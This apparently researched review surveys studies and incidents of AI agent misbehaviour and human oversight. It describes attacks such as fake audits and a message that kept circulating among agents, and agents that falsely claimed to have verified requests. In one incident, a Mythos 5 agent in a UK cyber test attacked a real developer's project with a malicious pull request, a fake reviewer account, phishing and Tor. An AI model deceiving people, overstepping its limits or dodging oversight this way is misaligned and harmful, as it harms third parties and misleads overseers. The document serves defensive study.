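Testing Ash alone could have shown that it followed rules an outsider could change, but not that it would share them, because no other agent would have been there to receive the link. A log reviewer would have seen the same link in Ash's memory before and after the tester's edits, and would have needed the document's history to notice that the rules had changed.

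The tester knew about the edits because they had made them. A manager at a human challenge point would have to notice somebody else's attack, which is much harder. The study has less evidence about that, but in another case, a tester posing as the owner got Ash to send a false emergency warning to its contacts, and several recipients contacted Shapira about it within minutes. These recipients were research participants, so they may have been more alert than ordinary recipients.

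### When the agents resisted or warned each other

Ash refused more than a dozen versions of a request to spread hidden instructions to other agents. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite flattery and assurances that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had revealed the private emails, would not alter them.

The agents Doug and Mira received an email from a tester who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly rejected it. But they confirmed their judgement by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the email said was stolen. An impostor would have given them the same reassurance. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account. If the email had been genuine, they would have agreed on the wrong conclusion.

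The tester saw only two refusals, which a simple test would have recorded as two passes. The researchers found the weakness, which live testing had not revealed, by reading the record of how the agents had reached their answers. A phone call to the owner would have been a better check.

On another occasion, Shapira asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like manipulation, and Mira announced that it would refuse them in future. It is encouraging that one agent questioned another's work without a prompt from a researcher. But the researchers could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

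People also misjudged what they saw. An owner shut down Flux because it and another agent seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. When a tester later created such a loop on purpose, the agents ended it themselves after about an hour. Human challenge can produce false alarms, just as automatic checks can.

### What the study can and cannot establish

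Shapira and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one counterexample is enough, and did not try to estimate failure rates. They selected the cases and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the paper does not show how often the testers' attempts succeeded. Comparing the two models is also risky, because the testers chose which agents to approach and half of the sixteen cases involve Ash.

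The paper lists cases where agents resisted as "failed attempts", meaning that the researchers failed to demonstrate a weakness. This wording reflects the paper's aim. Shapira's project page objects to it because the agents had acted correctly. The page lists ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours. One of the paper's eleven main cases, in which Doug taught Mira to download research papers, is moved to the safety list.

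The study's main gap, as evidence of what human challenge adds, is that nobody audited the same six agents for comparison. An ordinary audit would probably have caught some of the underlying problems before testing began. For instance, a review of permissions would have flagged that the agents had unrestricted command access and that the researchers had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. An audit seems more likely to have missed the impersonation across conversations and the shared document, but this is a guess until somebody tries both methods on one system. Six agents are also too few to reveal failures that occur only in a large network.

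Several of the testers and owners also co-wrote the paper. They had little reason to hide failures and some reason to find striking ones, which is roughly the opposite of the worry about a company's internal auditors. Their main safeguard was publishing many of the conversations and agents' logs. The *Agents of Chaos* website also has a page for proposed corrections, with a category for claims that the logs contradict. In one small, easily found discrepancy, the paper counts 124 emails in the list that Ash handed over, but Ash's message describes it as the last 100. The paper's count may well be correct, given Ash's record of inaccurate statements.

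OpenClaw's maintainers objected to the study, according to an unsigned page on the website OpenClaw Report. They reportedly said that the software is a personal assistant for one user, that the researchers tested no comparable product, and that connecting the agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, created the vulnerability. Shapira and colleagues concede that OpenClaw is not meant for several users, and call their system "homebrewed". The study is therefore limited evidence about OpenClaw used as intended, and without a comparison it is unclear whether other assistants would do better. The complaint about Moltbook is weaker, because the failures described above came through Discord and email.

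There doesn't seem to be a direct replication. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled follow-up, reported in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo AI and tested its assistant, Fo, against OpenClaw and other systems, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The agents worked in a simulated world of businesses and people, with traps such as a request that hints at sending an email without authorising it. Each trap had a matching task in which acting was the right choice, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

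OpenClaw did something the user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs, or 26%, compared with 6% for Fo. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which Olieslagers and colleagues say explains part of the difference. The Northeastern study could not provide a failure rate, but the 26% applies only to traps that the company designed. The graders checked the simulated mailboxes and business records as well as what the agents wrote, so a false report like Ash's would not have counted as success.

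Developers can also turn what live testers discover into repeatable tests. *WeClawArena* (2026) has 620 scenarios in which agents work across several users' files, and it records both the messages between agents and the final state of each workspace. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates publicly reported incidents with synthetic data, so that developers can rerun them before each release. An automated test could now check whether an agent that has rejected an impostor will do so again in a new conversation, but a person had to think of trying that first.

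## Attacks on a live platform of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (30 April 2026) describes attacks on a group of more than 100 agents that had been interacting for weeks on an internal company platform. Each agent had a human principal, and some people had several agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they did far more without prompting than the six agents in the Northeastern study.

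The agents posted, commented and voted in a shared forum and sent each other private messages. They could also schedule meetings, send money and trade goods in a marketplace. Votes and comments from other agents determined each agent's reputation, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The platform also limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. These safeguards mainly restrict agents that misbehave openly. The researchers, playing the attacker, got around them by working through agents in good standing or by registering new ones.

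### A message that kept circulating

In one attack, the researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a game in which each agent would share private data from its principal's wallet and pass the message on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for.

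The limits stopped the message, but only after every agent had disclosed data. Microsoft Research suggests also limiting how many times agents can forward a message. A limit of two would have confined the message to three agents, provided the platform could recognise reworded versions of it.

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a later Microsoft article by Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), reports a spread to more than 100 agents. The original account gives six agents and over 100 model calls, so the later article probably mistakes the number of calls for the number of agents.

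### A false accusation with 299 comments

In another attack, the researchers got one agent to post a made-up claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously. They then encouraged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, claiming for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

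This was false consensus on a large scale, and the voting system helped produce it. Votes made the claim more visible, which brought more comments and more invented evidence. A low score restricts an agent's tools, so a campaign like this could also disable its target or an agent that objects, although Microsoft Research does not report that this happened.

The principal of the agent that posted the accusation had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. A moderator who read all 299 comments would have found plenty of apparent evidence against the accused agent. It would have been more useful to ask for a log entry showing that agent probing for permissions, because no such entry existed.

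### Questions through a go-between

The researchers also obtained personal data without contacting the agent that held it. They asked a second agent to help the first one settle in and to report back to them. The second agent wrote its own friendly questions and never mentioned who had asked for the answers. Over five messages, the first agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The second agent passed everything to the researchers without its own principal's knowledge.

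An auditor who read only the first agent's messages would have seen a helpful colleague asking questions. The attacker's request appeared only in the go-between's messages, so the auditor would have had to connect the two records to find the source. It would have been easier to prevent the disclosure by requiring the first agent to get its principal's approval before sharing medical details, since the principal could have refused without knowing about the attacker.

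An approval step works less well when each request is harmless by itself. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on scheduling meetings. An attacker had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about one weekday, then tried to reconstruct the professor's week from the replies. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed the professor's free times and named the calendar events, but the attacker didn't always assemble the full calendar. A person approving the requests one at a time might well have accepted them all, so oversight here requires someone who can see the requests together.

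### Three confirmations from one attacker

The fourth attack is more worrying for independent verification because the agents looked for confirmation, whereas in the earlier attacks they mostly acted without checking. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only ordinary registration. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. Each agent contacted a target agent about the same invented audit, using different wording, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it.

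| Step | What the target agent saw | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An auditor asks for information | The attacker invented the audit |
| 2 | Two more auditors mention the same audit | The attacker controlled their accounts too |
| 3 | Each auditor names colleagues who can confirm the audit | The attacker chose whom the target would ask |
| 4 | The colleagues confirm it | The attacker confirmed its own claim |

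Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarized each conversation, including times and message counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third added the attacker's text to its standing instructions, which could have affected everything it did afterwards. The agents' principals were unaware of this.

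One agent reported that it had completed the verification, but the system logs contained no sign of it. A reviewer who asked the agent whether it had verified the request would have received a false yes, and would have had a better chance of discovering the problem by also asking whom it had consulted and how it had found them.

To see why the extra confirmations added nothing, suppose the target initially considers the audit equally likely to be real or fake, and each source is right 70% of the time. One confirmation raises the probability that the audit is real to 70%. Three independent confirmations raise it to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If the second and third sources only repeat the first, the probability stays at 70%. In the terms used earlier for panels of AI judges, the error correlation and the effective number of checkers are both 1.

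Even 70% is too high in this case. A confirmation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The attacker's accounts would have confirmed the audit either way, so the target should have stayed at 50%. Using three different AI models for the three accounts would have made no difference, because the same attacker would still have controlled them.

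The target could not have worked this out from the confirmations alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two reports. If two sources say yes, the messages look the same whether the second source investigated separately or copied the first, but the two cases justify different levels of confidence. No rule based only on the messages and the sources' usual accuracy can be right in both cases.

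Bara also measured how much false confidence repeated reports can create. A small language model read short memos about fictional companies and reported estimates of their revenue. Bara combined the reports as though they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same memo, it did so only 26% of the time, because the range had become much too narrow. With 16 reports, it did so 40% of the time if they all came from one memo and 93% of the time if each came from a different memo. The experiment had no attacker, so it shows the effect of counting one source many times, not how often agents would be deceived.

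The researchers at Microsoft had varied the wording of their messages, which weakens the obvious defence of looking for near-identical ones. Bara tested a filter that groups reports by the similarity of their text and treats each group as one source. For sets of four reports, rewording the explanations raised the filter's average count by about 1.4 sources, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.04. This filter mostly measured differences in wording, though others might do better.

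### What a separate channel would have needed

A useful check had to use a source outside the three messages. The target, or preferably its principal, could have found the audit department in the company's own directory and phoned it. The person who answered would need to know which audits were under way, and the agent would need to withhold the information until it had an answer. Asking another agent in the forum would have been a weaker check, since that agent might have heard about the audit from the same three accounts. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the agents Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when they checked a report of a stolen account through that same account.

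The agent needed to confirm both that the audit existed and that these particular auditors were entitled to read its private messages, since someone could pose as an auditor even if the audit was real.

The platform could do part of this work. Reid and colleagues recommend tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that other agents can see when several accounts have the same owner. That would have exposed the three auditors immediately, though it would not have stopped three people working together. Bara also points out that sources with separate recorded origins may still share an unrecorded one. Chugh and colleagues propose signed messages and tamper-evident records of conversations. These would prove who made a claim and make it easier to hold them responsible, but they wouldn't prove the claim true.

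Some agents on Microsoft's platform refused to treat agreement as proof, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." Better models may refuse more often, but there is evidence that newer models can still act on a claim they have identified as unverified. In tests with a student's agent and a professor's agent, Chugh and colleagues had one falsely tell the other that a commitment on its calendar had been cancelled. When both agents used GPT-5.4, the deception succeeded in every run. When one of them used Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded in 20% or 30% of runs, depending on which agent was the deceiver. The comparison favors Claude Opus 4.8 because the researchers had refined the attack against GPT-5.4. In one failed attack, the professor's agent demanded verification and offered another time, which protected the existing appointment with very little inconvenience to the student.

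### Agents that warned each other

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious without specific instructions to do so. One frequently posted warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data. Another responded to the forum's discussion of the attacks with a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents adopted the same habits before anyone had attacked them.

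This result is hopeful because a few agents improved the behaviour of others that had no experience of the attacks. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for how many agents changed or how far the success rate fell. The agents may also have learned to recognise these particular attacks without becoming much better at judging unfamiliar ones. The manifesto spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents repeated, so mistaken security advice could presumably spread the same way.

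Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* reports on a 16-day experiment with 80 agents in eight small virtual worlds. Some agents warned their neighbours about malicious content and then continued to interact with it. In one case, agents returned to a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack because they had stored the address in memory. The results suggest that a defence needs checking for days after it first appears to work. They don't show how common these failures are, because the researchers designed the worlds to expose weaknesses.

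Agents can also be too cautious. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Burkholz, 2026) found that agents that resist their peers' opinions are harder to manipulate but have more trouble reaching agreement. It proposes that agents adjust their trust in each peer separately, which preserved cooperation in its experiments. A company might similarly let agents arrange meetings on each other's word but require a separate check before they share medical records.

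### How often it happens, and whether anyone would notice

Microsoft's test shows that these failures can happen on a working platform with votes and rate limits, but not how often they would happen. The researchers chose the attacks and do not report how many attempts failed. They used one company's internal platform, where agents may have had more reason to trust each other than agents on the open internet would. Some of the models were already old at the time, although the later scheduling tests suggest that newer ones have similar weaknesses.

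According to Microsoft Research, none of the attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is convincing for the accusation, which depended on dozens of agents responding to one another, but less so for the false audit, which an auditor could probably simulate with one real agent and a few scripted senders. A method described in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) could test this. It compares live exchanges between agents with fixed and replayed messages, and measures whether an agent that first answered a question correctly switches to the wrong answer. Microsoft's account includes no such comparison. If scripted messages work as well as live agents, ordinary audits could easily test for this failure.

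Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that fake corroboration is common where identities are cheap. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a public registry where anyone can register AI agents and rate other people's. The registry runs on three blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake identities. Removing their reviews left between 16% and 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback. Fabricating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

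These figures come from a setting very different from a company's internal platform. The researchers inferred coordination from patterns of behaviour, and most of the registered agents were inactive placeholders. The study shows that people fake agreement on a large scale, but it does not show how often another agent relies on that agreement and causes harm.

It is also unknown whether people would have noticed the attacks on Microsoft's platform. Principals were unaware of the disclosures in the false audit, but Microsoft Research does not report asking any of them to watch for problems. People had some chance of spotting the accusation, which was visible in a public forum, and the circulating message, which used up the victims' budgets. The go-between and the false auditors left much less for a person to see. In the Northeastern study, people questioned a false emergency warning within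 minutes, but it had arrived in their own inboxes. Agents on Microsoft's platform also forwarded fabricated security alerts to their principals, and it would be useful to know how those people responded.

People find it harder to intervene when agents act quickly. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic observes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. A person who checks an agent's activity once a day would have been too late to stop a message that reached six agents and finished circulating within minutes. Requiring approval avoids this problem because the agent has to wait for a person's decision. Researchers could repeat the false audit with an approval step and some genuine requests to measure how many disclosures people prevent and how much legitimate work they block.

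## Two incidents in which people objected to what agents were doing

Microsoft Research did not report whether people could have stopped the attacks on its platform. In two other incidents, people noticed what agents were doing and objected while it was happening. Agents in the AI Village spent days looking for a contact list after people had told them it was imaginary. A year later, during a test by the UK government, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to press for approval, but the person who controlled the project refused.

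### Four days looking for a list that did not exist

The organisers of the AI Village describe the missing contact list in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. In mid-2025 the agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They ran mostly on their own for two hours a day. Each had its own computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat where visitors could also post.

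OpenAI's o3, whose main task was to find a venue, had made up a budget and a phone before it invented the 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 named its empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story, so anyone who saw only the name would assume it held 93 exported contacts.

As the search went on despite people's repeated objections, some agents began to make replacement lists. Claude Opus 4 searched its own mailbox and listed only the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 eventually included some media outlets around San Francisco.

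After four days the agents gave up the search and accepted that the list had never existed. AI Digest does not explain why. The organisers gave them a new task, finding someone to run the event on site, soon after they had stopped searching. The agents may have run out of places to look, or the repeated messages may eventually have had some effect. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 guests, so the search mainly wasted time.

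### Why telling the agents was not enough

According to AI Digest, the other agents tended to accept o3's inventions and write them into their memories. Each agent keeps its own memory notes, which carry over from one day to the next. The imaginary list was therefore probably recorded in the chat, in a file name and in the notes of more than one agent. A person's objection in the chat didn't change the file name or the notes, so an agent could start the next day from notes in which the search was still an open task. The organisers don't trace this day by day, and they say they are still working out why some information persists in the agents' collective memory while other information disappears. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and emailed a picture to the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini then apparently forgot about the artwork.

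The agents did act on some other messages from people. When someone pointed out that the sign-up form for the event was broken, Sonnet fixed it. Around day 20, the organisers asked the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park, and o3 immediately chose one. An agent can confirm that a form is broken by trying it, and the request about the park gave the agents something else to do. A message that a list does not exist is harder to act on, because a failed search could also mean that the list is in another folder. Asking o3 where the contacts came from might not have helped either, since it had also invented an alumni chat group.

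The agents also had some reason to be wary of visitors, since an agent that believed every message in the chat would have been easy to distract. Some visitors offered to make phone calls or reminded the agents that they had no budget, but others asked for emails about budgies or encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats.

The organisers had more power than the visitors. After the event they copied Gemini's unused artwork from its hard drive, so they could presumably have deleted the empty file too. AI Digest does not describe anyone doing so during the search. Holding back would make sense in an experiment about what agents do when left alone, but a company would have less reason to wait. Deleting the file might not have ended the search, because the agents' notes would still have referred to it. The organisers could also have replaced the file with a note saying that no list had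 ever existed, and corrected each agent's memory.

### The UK tests of July 2026

The other incident involved much newer models and real attempts at deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, describes the tests it ran in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI gave agents a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated company network. Seven models made 122 attempts, or runs, on two versions of the network.

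In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

These figures do not show how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which normally block dangerous behaviour. The agents therefore had no need to break out of their test environment. They also had not been told to leave real people alone. In some runs, AISI had supplied the wrong prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. However, some agents also overstepped in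 runs with the right instructions.

### A malicious update and a false reviewer

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first failed with the methods the exercise intended, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). It then found what looked like a link between the simulated network and a real developer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had also found in the network's records, which was a coincidence. The agent concluded that it could reach its target by infecting the developer's software.

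The developer maintained myNetwork, a free network-scanning program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, but a maintainer must accept it before it takes effect. The agent created an account named miraholt31 and opened a pull request that looked like a routine fix for a crash but contained hidden code that would download malware.

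Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the change while looking for projects to work on. He had no power to reject it, so he posted a public warning. According to Carrier Management (2026), which carries a Reuters report based partly on archived GitHub messages, the agent denied the accusation and opened another account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" agreed that the code was clean and urged the maintainer to accept it.

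The agent planned to post the false review a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look unconnected, according to the model's summarised reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The miraholt31 account then thanked the Brandt account for its "independent verification". The three false auditors on Microsoft's platform had confirmed one another in much the same way, but this agent acted without instructions from an attacker.

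Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He checked his conclusion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by it. Carrier Management reports that the maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons". Infobae orders the events slightly differently, reporting that the maintainer had already refused the change once when the false identities appeared.

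### What each check stopped

The maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project, but it does not seem to have stopped the agent. Infobae reports that the run ended because its allotted time ran out. According to SC Media, the agent had also sent emails with malicious downloads to the maintainer and another developer, partly to obtain GitHub passwords or similar credentials so that it could accept the change itself. If that had worked, the maintainer's refusal would not have kept the code out.

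Demir ran code from the agent in a sandbox on his own computer, SC Media reports, which gave him evidence that did not depend on anyone's word. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how the agent briefly gained full control inside the sandbox, tried to make its access permanent and watched for GitHub credentials. It recovered nothing, and AISI found no sign that it got out of the sandbox. Someone who ran the same code directly on a work computer might well have exposed the credentials it was looking for.

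Claude gave Demir useful help even though the attacker also ran on a Claude model. This is one case, and Demir already suspected the code, but it fits the earlier finding that a checker's evidence can matter more than the model behind it. The Brandt account also claimed to have read the code, but its agreement was worthless because the same agent controlled both accounts.

AISI's own staff learned of the incident on the morning of 28 July, when their security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get past restrictions on GitHub. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

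The response was quick, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that a monitor watching the tests in real time could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, and might not have been triggered if the agent had sent the same emails and comments over an ordinary connection.

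The alert identified one run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs for similar behaviour, using automated scanning and expert reading, and counted 19 actions. The review came too late to block any of them, but none of the earlier checks could have shown how far the problem extended. Reviewers can count only what they recognise, so 19 is best understood as a minimum. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 records of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

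### Material left for other agents

AISI tested the agents separately, but some of them found each other through GitHub. iTnews reports that in one run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own account's login details so that other agents on the same challenge could use them, and later left instructions for working together. Later agents found and used the accounts and other material, according to AISI, so the separate tests had in effect become a multi-agent system that nobody had designed.

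This makes the count of 10 runs harder to interpret. If one agent's material helped or encouraged another to overstep, the runs were not independent trials, and an evaluator who treated them as such would overstate how much evidence they provide about the model's usual behaviour.

Stopping an agent may not stop its plan. Accounts, messages and code can stay online after the run ends, just as the empty file stayed in place in the AI Village. In the myNetwork run, the agent also left the next AI agent a message that looked as if it came from an automated tool. According to the diagram that Willison reproduces, the message falsely described the change as approved and awaiting acceptance. Another agent could have taken this as a real decision by the maintainer. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users the agent had contacted.

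### How narrow was the margin?

AISI found no evidence of real harm, but judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It said the outcome depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The myNetwork case partly supports this judgement. Demir came across the project by chance, had no duty to inspect it and began to doubt himself when two accounts contradicted him. But the maintainer might have found the malware without Demir's warning. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is hard to say how much the refusal depended on Demir.

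In at least one other case, an attack failed for a reason that had little to do with people. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six providers of domain-name or tunnelling services, which can make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. It got past four tests meant to keep out bots and set up a malicious server to attack the simulated network. iTnews reports that the attack failed only because the server used a non-standard port. A port is a numbered channel for network traffic, and no real system of the relevant kind would have tried to reach the server on that one. This obstacle was an accident of the agent's set-up and not a safeguard.

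AISI has said it will add real-time monitoring, restrict internet access more finely and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. These measures would reduce the need for strangers to notice problems, but they would not help a maintainer who receives a similar proposal from an agent run by someone other than AISI.

### What the later reviews found

In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. AISI's blog lists publications up to 26 October, including its own follow-up of 23 October but no review by METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

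The main reviews of the July tests therefore come from AISI, which ran them, and from the developer of the model behind most of the actions. Both have published findings that reflect badly on themselves or their products, which is somewhat reassuring. An outside reviewer could still usefully check whether the scan of the 122 runs missed anything and whether the margin was as narrow as AISI thinks.

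Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's follow-up. Its researchers replayed the myNetwork run from different points, with changes to the notes that the model had written for itself. Infobae reports the results:

| Point in the run | Information given to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Original notes | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
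| Before the attack | Notes with a warning that its actions could harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | No added evidence | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| During the attack | Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers | Stopped by itself in 5% |

A warning before the attack had a large effect, but evidence during the attack had almost none. After several steps, the model took its own progress notes as evidence that its approach was sound and explained away signs of harm, a pattern Anthropic calls momentum. Its reasoning treated the project's maintainers as part of the simulation but described other people in the same conversation as real. Something similar may have happened in the AI Village, where the agents' notes probably kept them searching.

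AISI found less benefit from warnings. It repeatedly edited a summary of the model's actions to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The two groups may have added their warnings at different stages of the plan, which could explain the disagreement. When AISI asked whether continuing would be harmful, the model sometimes agreed that it would and then attacked anyway, so a supervisor who relied on its answer would have been misled.

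These experiments changed the model's notes or evidence, so they don't directly measure how it responds to a person's objection. They also concern one model in one unusual run, but Anthropic reports a similar result from another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The model still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

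According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The July incident can't confirm this, because the tests ran under AISI's monitoring.

### Objecting and having the power to block

The people in these incidents differed in what they could do about the problem as well as in what they knew.

| Who objected | Could they block the action? | What they relied on | When they acted | What happened to the shared record |
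|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who contradicted the AI Village agents | Not by posting a message | Presumably what they had seen in the public chat | Repeatedly, during the search | The search continued for four days |
| Demir | No | The code, which he ran in a sandbox | Before the maintainer had accepted the change | The agent posted denials and altered its proposal |
| The maintainer of myNetwork | Yes | Demir's warning and perhaps their own inspection | Before the code entered the project | The proposal was closed, with malware given as the reason |
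| AISI's staff | Yes, by ending the runs | Network traffic, then the agents' activity records | Up to three days after the first unsanctioned action | AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left |

In the AI Village, the search continued unless the agents chose to end it, so people could stop it only by persuading them. On GitHub, the code stayed out of the project until the maintainer accepted it, so nobody had to persuade the agent. An approval step works the same way when a company uses one for its agents' routine actions.

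The incidents differ in too many other ways to show that authority alone explains the outcomes. The AI Village agents were older models that had made a mistake, while Mythos 5 was pursuing a plan and lying about it. But a better argument from Demir probably would not have been enough by itself, because an open objection can show a deceptive agent what it needs to hide. The agent responded to his warning by rewriting its proposal. According to iTnews, it publicly described the malware as an accidental leftover, then quietly replaced it with a new version.

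Demir's objection still mattered because it gave the maintainer a reason to refuse. GitHub lets anyone raise a concern but leaves the decision to a few people. This arrangement has advantages for overseeing agents too, because if every visitor to the AI Village could have halted the agents, the people who wanted emails about budgies could have stopped useful work. But an agent can concentrate its pressure on whoever makes the decision, as Mythos 5 did with its false reviewer and its emails.

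The insurer could face a similar problem with the roof claim. Suppose an employee notices that the storm was on 28 May and posts this in a team chat. The payment agent will still read 3 June in the claim record and send the money. The employee needs a way to hold the payment. Someone also has to correct the date in the record, or another agent may later approve the same claim. The agents must not have the credentials to release the hold.

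## People reviewing agents' work: user studies and approval steps

An approval step lets a person stop an agent only if the person notices that something is wrong. The maintainer who refused the malicious code had one proposal to consider and a stranger's warning about it. An employee who supervises agents may receive dozens of requests an hour, nearly all harmless, with no warning about a bad one.

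### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its standard display lists every step the agent takes, with summaries and screenshots.

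In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

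The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Another participant added two side dishes to the pizza order, read in the agent's log that the cart held three items, and believed it, though there were only two. One person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

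The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation display gave a short written explanation with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was right | Average time per task |
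|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible page without showing that it misread the page.

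### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. It kept the full record of the agent's steps and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could check things themselves in a web browser.

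The paper gives its results as percentages and averages, which are enough to work out the counts below.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
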